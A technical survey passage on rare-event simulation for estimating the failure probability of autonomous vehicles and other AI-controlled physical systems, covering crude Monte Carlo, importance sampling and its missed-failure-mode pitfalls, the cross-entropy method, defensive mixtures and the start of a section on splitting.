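# Estimating rare failures of AI-controlled physical systems: where classical variance reduction breaks down and what replaces it

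## The estimation problem and why plain simulation is not enough

Rare-event simulation uses computer experiments to estimate the probabilities of events that almost never occur in an ordinary run. Its methods come from fields such as queueing, communication networks, insurance and finance. More recently, researchers have applied them to intelligent physical systems, such as autonomous vehicles and assistive robots, whose behaviour depends on learned or otherwise complex software. Manufacturers and regulators need to know how often such a machine will fail in use, and for a machine fit for release that rate should be very small. Liu and Feng (2022), in the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that a vehicle as safe as a human driver would have one fatal crash in about 100 million miles. Simulation is the remaining option because counting such crashes on public roads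 would take far too long and endanger the public, and formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, does not scale to large neural networks.

### The job

The tester starts from a nominal distribution p, the probability distribution of scenarios expected in real use. A scenario is one draw of everything random in a test, such as where the other cars start, what their drivers do, the weather, and the sensor noise over time. A simulator runs the system through the scenario, and a failure criterion determines whether the system failed. The failure set is the set of all scenarios in which the system fails. The tester wants to estimate the failure probability μ, the probability that a scenario drawn from p is in the failure set.

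*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) estimated the failure rate of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI. Each scenario put six vehicles on a simulated highway for at most ten seconds, with random weather, starting positions, speeds and driver behaviour. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. About one run in 10,000 failed. At roughly 20 metres per second, a run covers 200 metres, so this is about one failure per 1,250 miles.

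Such a figure is only as good as p. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) learned p from recorded highway traffic by training neural networks to imitate the drivers. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) instead used a specification for p, a sensor-noise distribution that sets an upper limit on a compliant sensor's errors, which grow with distance. A failure probability under this p would describe the specification rather than any particular sensor. Better sampling reduces the statistical error in μ for a given p, but it doesn't correct the error caused by an unrealistic p.

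### Crude Monte Carlo and its run count

The simplest estimate of μ, called crude Monte Carlo, is the fraction of failures among n independent scenarios drawn from p. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 otherwise. Then Z has mean μ and, because Z² = Z, variance μ − μ² = μ(1−μ). The average of Z over n runs also has mean μ, and its variance is μ(1−μ)/n.

For a small μ, absolute error says little. If μ is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of zero is off by only one in a million and is still useless. The sensible measure is the relative variance, the variance of one run's output divided by μ²:

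μ(1−μ) / μ² = (1−μ)/μ ≈ 1/μ

(Some papers call this quantity, or its square root, the relative error.) With n runs, the standard deviation of the estimate is √((1−μ)/(nμ)) as a fraction of μ. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so an error of at most 10% requires

n = 1.96² (1−μ) / (0.1² μ) ≈ 384/μ

Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, round the required number of runs to 400/μ, which is 4 × 10⁵ runs at μ = 10⁻³ and 4 × 10⁸ at μ = 10⁻⁶. The tester needs to see about 400 failures whatever the value of μ.

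The formula treats the average as normally distributed, which is reasonable once there are hundreds of failures. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. For the same accuracy, it requires 2,000/μ runs. The constant is larger because the guarantee doesn't rely on the normal approximation, but the number of runs still grows in proportion to 1/μ.

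With far fewer runs than this, simulation usually finds no failures. Warner and colleagues put a commercial self-driving truck's software through 2,000 crude Monte Carlo runs of a manoeuvre in which another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck. The runs took 26 hours and 14 minutes and produced no collision. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only a failure probability above about 1.5 × 10⁻³. If the true probability were 10⁻⁶, the 4 × 10⁸ runs needed would take one machine about 600 years at the same pace. They would cost about $6.3 million at the $1.20 an hour that Warner and colleagues quote for a cloud processor. Using more machines would take less time but cost the same, and the estimate would cover only one manoeuvre and one version of the software. Developers change the software often, and each new version needs a new estimate.

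These objections to crude Monte Carlo apply only when failures are rare. In the OpenPilot study, it was more efficient than the more elaborate method for events with probabilities above about one in a thousand.

### What variance reduction promises

The number of runs needed is proportional to the relative variance, so the remedy is to make each run's output less variable while keeping its average at μ. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) gives the usual target of reducing the variance of one run from order μ to order μ², up to a logarithmic factor. The number of runs then grows with log(1/μ) instead of 1/μ. When μ falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, 1/μ increases a thousandfold, while log(1/μ) only doubles.

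Theorists make the promise precise by considering a whole family of problems in which failure becomes ever rarer, and asking what happens to the relative variance as μ approaches zero. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, set out the two common standards. An estimator has logarithmic efficiency, also called asymptotic efficiency, if

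log E[Z²] / log μ → 2

where Z is now the output of one run, including any correcting weight. A variance cannot be negative, so E[Z²] is never below μ² and the ratio can never exceed 2. Crude Monte Carlo has E[Z²] = μ and a ratio of 1. An estimator that reaches 2 needs a number of runs that grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ. Bounded relative error is stricter: the relative variance stays below a fixed constant however small μ becomes, so a fixed number of runs is enough at any level of rarity. Between the two lies the "efficiency certificate" of Arief and colleagues, which requires the number of runs to grow no faster than some polynomial in log(1/μ).

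All of these statements describe the limit as μ goes to zero, but a tester has one system with a fixed μ, so the constants matter. Norden and colleagues used splitting, whose relative variance grows as log(1/μ) in theory. At a failure probability near 10⁻⁴, it cut the variance by at most a factor of ten. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than the ratio of 1/μ to log(1/μ).

Three classical methods recur throughout this subject.

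Importance sampling draws scenarios from a proposal distribution q under which failures are more frequent. It weights each failure by the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) so that the estimate still averages to μ. In the classical theory, good proposals centre on the dominating points, the most likely failing scenarios in each region of the failure set.

Splitting divides the route to failure into stages, such as ever smaller gaps between two cars, and estimates the chance of getting from each stage to the next. Each chance is moderate, so estimating it takes relatively few simulation runs, and the product of the chances is μ.

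With control variates, the tester still samples from the nominal distribution. In each run, the tester also records a control, a second quantity whose mean is known, and uses its deviation from that mean to correct the estimate. The stronger the correlation between the control and failure, the more variance the correction removes.

### Why intelligent physical systems are awkward

All three methods rely on knowledge of the system. Lam (2021) calls this requirement "no free lunch" in the lecture slides *Variance Reduction and Rare-Event Simulation*. An analyst can work out on paper how a single queue overflows and design the sampling to match, but the necessary knowledge is much harder to get for a self-driving car.

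One reason is that the software is usually a black box, which the tester can run but cannot analyse mathematically. Access to source code may not change this. OpenPilot's code was public, but its perception networks came as binary files, and a large neural network is hard to analyse even when every weight is available.

The number of random inputs is another difficulty. The highway scenario of O'Kelly and colleagues had about 500, of which 404 were weights in the neural network that drove the surrounding cars. In the truck tests, fresh noise entered the perceived position of the nearest vehicle at every timestep, so longer scenarios had more random variables. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, reports that practitioners already use splitting-type methods and regard high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation.

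Failures also come in unrelated kinds, called failure modes, which occupy separate regions of the failure set. Norden and colleagues found four clusters of OpenPilot failures, divided by weather and by the relative speed of the vehicles. In direct sunlight the system could miss the car in front and run into it, and in heavy rain it could misjudge the lane boundaries. A tester who had found only the sunlight crashes would have no particular reason to look for the other failures.

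Behaviour can also change abruptly, so a method that relies on danger building up gradually may provide no warning. In one of the sunlight crashes, the perception system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planning software used that uncertainty poorly. The estimated position jumped forward, and OpenPilot accelerated into the car. Neither component had failed on its own. The truck software has safety overrides and separate driving modes, and a switch between them could likewise turn a small change in the inputs into a large change in the outcome.

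Finally, simulations are slow to run. When O'Kelly and colleagues moved from a driving policy without cameras to one that needed rendered images, each simulation took about 15 times as long. They cut the number of runs allotted to learning a proposal from 500,000 to 20,000.

### The curse of rarity

Machine learning copes with many variables better than classical sampling does, so it looks like the natural way out. Liu and Feng (2024), in the published article *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why rarity gets in the way there as well. A neural network learns by following a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its weights, and the training program estimates that gradient by averaging over sampled data. Let B be the safety-critical events and P(B) their probability. Liu and Feng make two assumptions:

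- the uncritical data contribute nothing to the gradient on average;
- the squared gradient of a sample is unrelated to whether the sample is critical.

The ordinary average has the same mean as one that sets every uncritical contribution to zero, but its variance is at least 1/P(B) times as large, because setting those contributions to zero leaves only a fraction P(B) of the mean squared gradient. If critical events have a probability of 10⁻⁶, the variance is at least a million times as large.

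Liu and Feng define rarity as r = −log₁₀ P(B) and describe the variance as growing exponentially with r. Since 10^r equals 1/P(B), this is the same growth as in crude Monte Carlo. Importantly, the problem also affects training, because a network needs examples of failures to learn to recognise or generate them, and a safer system produces fewer.

Liu and Feng acknowledge that their assumptions are meant to simplify the theory, and that the second fits best at the start of training, when the weights are still random. The theorem also compares only two ways of using data drawn from the nominal distribution, so it does not rule out deliberately training the network on critical events, which is the first remedy they propose. Deciding which events count as critical is the hard part. Crashes alone may not be enough, according to the preprint, because the network must also learn from near misses.

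Rarity and high dimensionality are harder to handle together than separately. The variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Liu and Feng give this as the reason most vehicle tests based on it have been limited to short scenes with few other road users. Deep learning can handle many variables, but it has too few safety-critical examples to learn from. In perception tasks, ordinary data can outnumber safety-critical data by more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing techniques work only up to ratios of about a thousand to one.

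### What access the tester has

Which methods are open to a tester depends on what the simulator and the system's owner make available. The survey by Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, sorts algorithms partly on this basis. The main kinds of access are these:

| Access | What it provides | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
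| Pass or fail only | One yes or no per run | Crude Monte Carlo; training a classifier to predict failure |
| Score function | A number for how close the run came to failure | Splitting; searches that move step by step towards failure |
| Likelihood of each scenario | The value of p(x) | The weights in importance sampling; ranking failures by how likely they are |
| Save and restart | A run that can resume from a stored intermediate state | Branching from a dangerous moment; tree searches |
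| Gradients or network weights | The effect of small input changes, or the network itself | Gradient-based search; formal proofs for small networks |

A tester may have the kind of access in the third row without the kind in the fourth. Norden and colleagues required only one number from each run of OpenPilot, the smallest time to collision. They point out that a manufacturer can agree to this without revealing how its software makes decisions. For collision avoidance, the most common score is the miss distance, which is the smallest distance between two vehicles.

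Likelihoods are often available even when the system is a black box, because the tester, not the manufacturer, builds the traffic and noise models. They become unavailable if the simulator adds internal randomness that it does not expose. Restarting can be difficult because many simulators can return to the beginning and step forward but cannot start from an arbitrary state. Driving software that runs its components in parallel may also behave differently when given the same scenario twice. To make OpenPilot's runs repeatable, Norden and colleagues had to supply it with the simulator's clock and force its control components to run in a fixed order.

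## Importance sampling: how it works and when it misses failures

The hard part of importance sampling is choosing the proposal q, the distribution to sample from instead of p. A good proposal can make an estimate from a few thousand runs as accurate as one from several million runs sampled from p, but a bad proposal can give a wrong estimate with a small error bar.

### The estimator

The tester draws n scenarios x₁, …, xₙ independently from q, runs each of them, and computes

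μ̂ = (1/n) Σ 1{xᵢ fails} · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where 1{xᵢ fails} equals 1 if the system fails in scenario xᵢ and 0 otherwise. If q produces a certain failing scenario ten times as often as p does, each occurrence counts as a tenth of a failure. Writing S for the failure set, the average comes out right because q cancels:

E[μ̂] = ∫_S [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = ∫_S p(x) dx = μ

The only requirement is that q gives some probability to every failing scenario that can occur under p. Any such proposal makes the estimator unbiased, however badly it suits the problem, so unbiasedness says very little about the quality of an estimate. The quality depends on the mean square of one run's output Z:

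E[Z²] = ∫_S p(x)²/q(x) dx

This integral becomes large if q is much smaller than p anywhere in the failure set.

The proposal that removes all variance is the nominal distribution restricted to failures, q*(x) = p(x)/μ inside the failure set and zero outside. Every draw from q* fails and has weight μ, so a single run gives the exact answer. As O'Kelly and colleagues point out, nobody can use q* directly, because its formula contains the unknown μ. The tester would also have to know in advance which scenarios fail. Most methods for choosing a proposal therefore try to get close to q*.

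### Dominating points and the classical recipe

The classical recipe assumes a Gaussian nominal distribution with mean λ and covariance matrix Σ. Let c be the most likely failing scenario, and let r be its distance from λ in standard deviations, so that r² = (c−λ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(c−λ). The obvious proposal keeps the covariance and moves the mean to c. Its likelihood ratio is

p(x)/q(x) = exp( −r²/2 − (c−λ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−c) )

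The sign of the last term depends on which side of a plane x lies. The plane passes through c and, after rescaling by Σ, is perpendicular to the line from λ to c. For a failing scenario on the plane or on the side away from λ, the term (c−λ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−c) is zero or positive, so the weight is at most exp(−r²/2). Apart from slowly varying factors, μ is also about exp(−r²/2), so the squared output is at most about μ², as logarithmic efficiency requires. For a failing scenario on the same side as λ, the term is negative, and the weight grows exponentially with the distance from the plane.

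A single shifted Gaussian therefore works only if the whole failure set lies beyond one plane. Every convex failure set does. For other shapes the tester needs several dominating points, which Arief and colleagues define as a minimal set of points such that every failing x satisfies (c−λ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−c) ≥ 0 for at least one of them. The recipe is then a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each dominating point:

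q = α₁N(c₁, Σ) + α₂N(c₂, Σ) + …

with positive shares αⱼ that add up to one. Each failing scenario lies beyond the plane of at least one point, and that point's component keeps the weight under control. Arief and colleagues prove that the mixture meets their efficiency certificate under mild conditions on the shape of the failure set near its most likely point. Their bound on the relative variance grows in proportion to the number of components, so superfluous points cost runs.

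To find the points, an optimiser searches for the most likely failing scenario, removes everything beyond its plane, and searches what remains, repeating until no failing scenario is left. The procedure extends to other light-tailed distributions, where the proposal multiplies p(x) by exp(sᵀx) and rescales the result. This is called exponential tilting, and for a Gaussian it is the same as moving the mean. The procedure needs a description of the failure set that an optimiser can search exhaustively. For a black box, the tester has only the failures found so far and no proof that the search is complete.

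### A missed failure mode

A small example shows the effect an incomplete search can have. Let X be a standard normal disturbance, and let the system fail if X ≥ 4 or X ≤ −4, as a vehicle might leave its lane on either side. The dominating points are 4 and −4. Suppose the tester has found only the point at 4 and uses N(4,1) as the proposal.

About half of all draws from N(4,1) exceed 4, so 10,000 runs contain about 5,000 failures. Their weights, exp(8−4x), fall smoothly from 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ at x = 4 as x increases. The tester reports a failure probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 2%. The 95% confidence interval, 3.0 to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, is far below the true value of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

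The estimator is still unbiased. A draw from N(4,1) falls below −4 with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the chance of at least one such draw in 10,000 runs is about six in a trillion. That draw would have a weight of at least e²⁴, or 2.6 × 10¹⁰, and would push the estimated probability above 2.6 million. Averaged over all possible repetitions of the experiment, these huge estimates make up exactly for the missing half, but a tester will almost certainly never see one.

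The proposal's true relative variance is about 10¹⁵, far worse than the 1.6 × 10⁴ of crude Monte Carlo. But the tester computes a relative variance of about 4.5 from the sample, and other checks based on the weights also pass, because every weight in the sample comes from the region that the proposal covers. An equal mixture of N(4,1) and N(−4,1) has a true relative variance of about 4.5. With that mixture, keeping the error to at most 10% takes about 1,700 runs, compared with six million for crude Monte Carlo.

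Arief and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. The system fails if X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, where k lies between 0 and 3, and the proposal is N(γ,1). As γ grows and failure becomes rarer, two things happen:

- The true relative variance grows exponentially in γ.
- If the number of runs n grows only as a polynomial in γ, the estimate settles on P(X ≥ γ), which leaves out the other region. The probability that it differs from that value by more than a fraction ε is of order γ/(nε²) at most. Meanwhile, the relative variance computed from the sample almost certainly stays below a polynomial, so the estimator looks efficient.

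For k of 1 or more, the missed region raises the mean square ratio E[Z²]/μ² to roughly exp(γ²[2 − (k−1)²/2]). This grows with γ as long as k is below 3, which explains the limit at k = 3.

The underlying problem was known well before anyone tested learned software in this way. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, gave examples in which the standard choice of proposal provably performs badly. In some, the variance increases as the event becomes rarer, and in others it is infinite. In all of them, the rare event can happen in more than one way, and their remedy is to give explicit weight to the less likely ways. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities*, addressed the counterexamples with mixtures of tilted distributions. These remedies work when the analyst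 can list the ways the system can fail, which testers of a black box usually can't do.

### When a missed mode does little harm

Bai and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the under-estimation theorem, argue that the classical theory is too strict because it judges an estimator by its variance. Events too improbable to appear in any experiment of realistic size can make the variance huge, but whether missing them makes the estimate wrong depends on how much of μ they account for.

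Each row puts the second region of the example in a different place, with the same N(4,1) proposal and 10,000 runs. The estimate is always about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

| Second failure region | True μ | Shortfall of the report | True relative variance | Chance that any run reaches the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X ≤ −3 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 98% | 4 × 10¹² | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| X ≤ −4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
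| X ≤ −6 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.003% | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The relative variance is a poor guide to the error in the estimate. Of the three positions for the second region, −3 gives the smallest relative variance, but the estimate is too low by a factor of more than forty. At −6 the relative variance is still enormous, even though the estimate is nearly perfect.

Bai and colleagues replace it with a criterion called probabilistic efficiency. A method meets this criterion if its estimate lies close to μ with high probability when the number of runs grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ. The strong form requires the relative error to tend to zero, while the weak form only requires it to stay below 100%, so that the estimate has roughly the right order of magnitude.

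The argument splits the failure set into a main part, which the proposal covers efficiently, and a remainder, which has probability μ₂ under p and q₂ under q. The estimate of the main part may be inaccurate, but this is unlikely by Chebyshev's inequality. One of the n runs may also land in the remainder and contribute a very large weight, which happens with probability at most n·q₂. If neither happens, the estimate is low by a fraction of about μ₂/μ. The proposal is therefore strongly efficient in the new sense if both n·q₂ and μ₂/μ tend to zero. Bai and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions for light-tailed distributions, tilting towards the single most likely dominating point achieves this. If several points tie for most likely, the mixture has to include all of them.

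Their experiments support this. In one, a random walk of ten steps fails if it ever exceeds a set level, which gives ten dominating points. With 10,000 runs, a single Gaussian centred on the most likely point estimated μ as 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% margin of 0.52 × 10⁻⁸. The mixture of all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 1.12 × 10⁻⁸, about twice as wide, because it drew many of its runs from regions that contribute almost nothing. Only about 85% of μ lay on the most likely point's side of its plane, but the single Gaussian still estimated the total accurately because the neighbouring regions were close enough for some of its draws to reach them with moderate weights. Leaving out a dominating point is therefore less serious when the proposal still reaches the region around it.

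In another experiment, a small neural network classified an image of a handwritten digit with Gaussian noise added to each of the image's 784 pixels. A week of computing found the first 100 dominating points, and there may have been many more. Proposals with 1 to 41 points gave nearly the same estimates, which agreed with crude Monte Carlo wherever it was feasible. Finding every dominating point, as the classical method requires, is impractical for a problem of this size, but using only some of them can work.

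The result has limits. When Bai and colleagues let the random walk fail in both directions, it had two equally likely dominating points. Using only one of them gave an estimated failure probability of 9.4 × 10⁻⁸, against 1.93 × 10⁻⁷ from the full mixture. The confidence interval was narrow and did not reveal that the estimate missed about half the failure probability. Such an estimate still meets the weak form of probabilistic efficiency, but a safety case probably should not rely on it.

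Confidence intervals are also less reliable. In the one-sided random walk, nominal 95% intervals from the single-point proposal covered the true value only about 89% of the time at one level of rarity. At another level, intervals from the full mixture covered it only 86% of the time. A wider interval proposed by Bai and colleagues covered it about 99% of the time.

The tester must have found all of the most likely dominating points, and the number of runs must not be exponentially large. The second condition is easy to meet when each simulation takes a lot of computation. The first is much harder to check on a black box, where a search may find a minor failure and stop. Even the region around the most likely failing scenario may not hold most of μ, because at a fixed level of rarity, a wide region around a slightly less likely point can hold more. Calculating each region's share of μ requires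 a finer analysis than the theory of exponential rates provides, and Bai and colleagues note that such an analysis exists for relatively few problems. They recommend the classical criteria wherever it is practical to find every dominating point.

They also call for diagnostics that would detect a violation of the sample-size condition. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) studies proposals that are not necessarily optimal and introduces new diagnostics for rare events. But no diagnostic that uses only the weighted sample can reveal a region that the proposal never sampled. The 10,000 runs would almost certainly look the same in all three rows of the table, so distinguishing the cases requires scenarios from a different source. For the region at −3, 10,000 crude Monte Carlo runs would be enough, since about 14 of them would fail.

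### Weight collapse in many dimensions

A proposal can cover every failure mode and still give a high-variance estimate, because the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor for each random input. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) write out this ratio in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* for a system that receives a random disturbance at every timestep. The terms for the system's own behaviour appear in both the nominal distribution p and the proposal q, so they cancel. This leaves the product over timesteps of the disturbance's nominal density divided by its proposal density. Small mismatches between these densities multiply, so the variance can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

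Suppose that each input is standard normal and that the proposal is 10% too wide, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Writing s for the proposal's standard deviation, the mean squared weight for one input is

s² / √(2s² − 1) = 1.21 / √1.42 ≈ 1.015

This has almost no effect for a single input. For 100 inputs the factor is 1.015409¹⁰⁰, or about 4.6, and for 1,000 inputs it is about 4.4 million. If the failure depends only on other variables, the mean square of the estimator's output increases by the same factor. Proposals that are too narrow do worse. At a standard deviation of 0.9, the factor for 100 inputs is about 17, and below 0.71 it is infinite even for one input.

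In a sample, the problem appears as weight collapse, where a few scenarios carry nearly all of the total weight. Unlike a missed mode, this is often visible in the sample because the weights are so uneven.

Here too, the variance overstates the number of runs needed. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) shows that in a fairly general setting this number is about e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(target/proposal) over scenarios drawn from the target distribution. If the target is the nominal distribution and the proposal is 10% too wide, D is 0.0085 per input, which gives about 5,000 runs for 1,000 inputs. The mean squared weight is much larger, at 4.4 million, because a few very rare and very large weights dominate it. The number of runs needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, reaching about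 26 million for 2,000 inputs.

Even a correctly centred proposal can have high variance when there are many inputs. *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Dieker and Lam, 2023) considers a failure that requires every one of d independent Gaussian inputs to exceed a threshold. The failure set is convex, with a single dominating point at its corner, and the shifted Gaussian is logarithmically efficient. But a draw centred on the corner exceeds the threshold in each input only half the time, so it lands in the failure set with probability 2⁻ᵈ. Suppose there are eight inputs and each must exceed one standard deviation, which gives μ = 4 × 10⁻⁷. By the paper's formula, the relative variance is about 1,300, compared with about 6 for a one-input problem with the same μ and 2.5 million for crude Monte Carlo. The method still helps, but much less than the label "efficient" implies.

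### The cross-entropy method

When the tester cannot derive a good proposal, they can search for one. In the cross-entropy method, the tester chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters θ, such as Gaussians with an adjustable mean, and searches for the member q_θ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal q*. This is a sensible goal because Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that this divergence governs the required number of runs. Minimising it amounts to maximising the average of log q_θ(x) over failing scenarios, which is maximum-likelihood fitting to a sample of failures.

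The difficulty is that the tester has no such sample to begin with. The method gets round this with a series of easier problems, and it needs a score function to define them:

1. Draw N scenarios from the current proposal, which at the start is usually the nominal distribution, and run them.
2. Rank the runs by score. Set a temporary failure threshold so that a fixed fraction ρ of them, often between 1% and 20%, counts as failures. If this threshold would go beyond the real one, use the real one.
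3. Weight each of these temporary failures by its likelihood ratio, and refit θ to the weighted scenarios. If the family is Gaussian, the new mean is their weighted average.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one. Then draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate from it.

The search can do no better than the best distribution in the family. Consider again a system that fails if X ≥ 4 or X ≤ −4, and let the family consist of Gaussians with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. The two failure regions mirror each other, so the best-fitting mean is zero, and even a perfect search returns the nominal distribution and doesn't reduce the variance.

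In practice, the search tends to end at a worse proposal. Suppose N is 1,000, ρ is 1%, and the score is the absolute value of X. The first round keeps the ten most extreme draws, which lie near 2.8 or −2.8. By chance, their average is typically about 0.9 away from zero, say to the right. The second round then samples from N(0.9, 1), and its ten most extreme draws are almost certainly all on the right, because a comparably extreme draw on the left appears in only about one round in fifty. The mean then climbs past 4, and the search ends with essentially the one-sided proposal of the earlier example. The final estimate is half the true value, with a small standard error.

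A richer family can prevent this. If the variance is also adjustable, the ideal fit in this example is a wide Gaussian that covers both regions. With many inputs, however, the extra width means more samples are needed, because of its effect on the weights described above. A mixture of two Gaussians fits well, but the tester must know that two are needed. Arief and colleagues therefore require a family flexible enough to represent all the dominating points and a search that converges to them. In tests of their own method, Deep-PrAE, a single Gaussian consistently gave estimates that were too low.

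### Early use on driving

Ding Zhao and colleagues brought importance sampling to automated driving under the name "accelerated evaluation", in a 2016 study of lane changes and a 2017 study of car following. O'Kelly and colleagues describe this early work as applying the cross-entropy method to simple two-dimensional scenarios. Their 2018 study applied the method to a highway scenario with far more random inputs.

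The proposal adjusted the starting positions, angles and speeds of the surrounding cars, and also the weights in the last layer of the neural network that drove them. O'Kelly and colleagues restricted the search tightly to avoid collapse of the importance weights. They let the mean of each of the 404 network weights move by at most 0.01 and kept the covariance fixed. This caution is understandable, because shifting each of 404 independent Gaussian inputs by just a tenth of a standard deviation multiplies the mean squared importance weight by about 57. But a proposal this restricted cannot reach failures that require the other cars to drive very differently.

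For the starting conditions, the nominal distributions were Beta distributions with both shape parameters equal to 2, and the search allowed values from 1.5 to 7. If failures can occur near the limits of the starting conditions, a shape parameter of 4 or more makes the mean squared weight infinite, because the proposal thins out too quickly there.

For the driving policy without cameras, the method ran 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations with ρ = 1%. In each round it moved only part of the way to the new fit, and at the end it kept the proposal whose worst 1% of runs were most dangerous, rather than the last one. The learned proposal placed the surrounding cars to box in the vehicle under test and made the cars behind it 20% faster. It produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous events as crude Monte Carlo and reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16, with the best results for the rarest events.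 For the camera-based policy, it produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events.

These gains don't count the 500,000 runs the search used for learning before the 100,000 that produced the estimate. At the best reduction, a factor of 16, those 100,000 runs are as precise as 1.6 million crude ones, so the whole procedure uses a little over a third of the runs that crude Monte Carlo would need. At a reduction of 2, it uses three times as many.

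O'Kelly and colleagues compared importance sampling with crude Monte Carlo at four thresholds for each of the two policies, and importance sampling gave the lower estimate in seven of the eight comparisons. For the policy without cameras, the baseline was a crude run of 1.3 million simulations. At a time-to-collision threshold of 0.19 seconds, that baseline gave 1.33 × 10⁻³ and importance sampling gave 1.08 × 10⁻³, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. For the camera-based policy at 0.24 seconds, crude Monte Carlo gave 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ and importance sampling gave 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, again about 2.5 standard errors apart.

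This pattern would appear if the sampler missed part of the failure set, or if the sample happened not to include a few very large weights. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the estimates at different thresholds come from the same runs and the other differences are within the noise. The comparison was possible only because these events, with probabilities of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, were common enough for crude Monte Carlo to measure, and at 10⁻⁸ there would have been no such measurement to compare with.

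### Defensive mixtures

A cheap precaution is to draw part of the sample from the nominal distribution. In a defensive mixture, the tester replaces q with

q′(x) = a·p(x) + (1−a)·q(x)

where a is a small share such as 10%. Since q′ is never smaller than a·p, no weight can exceed 1/a. Bai and colleagues use the same inequality to bound the weights of their tilted mixtures. The cap on the weights also limits the mean square:

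E[Z²] ≤ μ/a, so the relative variance is at most 1/(aμ) − 1

The estimator therefore never needs more than about 1/a times as many runs as crude Monte Carlo, and its variance can't be infinite, no matter how poor q is or how many inputs the scenario has. When q is good, this protection increases the mean square only slightly. With a = 10%, it multiplies the mean square by at most 1/0.9, an increase of about 11%.

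In the two-sided example with the proposal N(4,1), drawing 10% of the runs from the nominal distribution reduces the true relative variance from about 10¹⁵ to about 8 × 10⁴, but usually leaves the tester's estimate almost unchanged. Of 10,000 runs, about 1,000 come from the nominal distribution, and each of these falls below −4 with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The chance that the sample contains even one failure on that side is therefore about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, the tester still reports about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true failure probability, with a small standard error.

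The tester will notice when a run lands on the left, because its weight of 10 adds 10⁻³ to the estimate, making it about thirty times larger, and the standard error grows accordingly. But a 95% chance of seeing such a run requires about 95,000 runs from the nominal share, which means 950,000 runs in total. Crude Monte Carlo would need only the 95,000. A defensive mixture thus limits how much a bad proposal can increase the variance, but it discovers a missed failure mode no sooner than crude Monte Carlo would with the nominal share of the budget.

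## Splitting: reaching failure in stages and when the stages mislead

Splitting keeps the nominal distribution and works towards failure in stages, using a score function to decide which runs are getting closer. It needs no proposal or likelihood ratios, so it avoids the weight collapse that affects importance sampling when a scenario has many random inputs. However, the estimate depends on the score much as importance sampling depends on the proposal. A poor score usually makes the estimate too low, and the error is hard to detect from the output.

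### The algorithm

Let S(x) be the score of scenario x, such as the smallest gap between two cars. Lower scores are more dangerous, and the system fails if S(x) ≤ 0. The tester sets decreasing levels L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = 0 and writes F_k for the set of scenarios that score L_k or less. Each set contains the next, and the last is the failure set, so

μ = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_K | F_{K−1})

To estimate one of the conditional probabilities, the tester needs scenarios that have already passed the previous level. Splitting produces them by copying:

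1. Draw N scenarios from the nominal distribution and run them.
2. Rank the runs by score, and set the next level so that a fixed fraction ρ of them, often 10%, passes. If this level would lie beyond failure, use the failure threshold.
3. Discard the runs that did not pass, and copy the others until there are N again.
4. Re-randomise the copies so that they differ from one another, while keeping each of them at or below the level.
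5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches failure. The estimate is ρ^(K−1) times the fraction of the last N runs that fail.

Splitting dates from the 1950s. The version used here, which sets its levels during the run, is called adaptive multilevel splitting. Since 2001, structural engineers have used a static form, called subset simulation, to estimate how often buildings and other structures fail. In the static form, a scenario is a fixed list of random inputs. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces subset simulation back to the older splitting methods.

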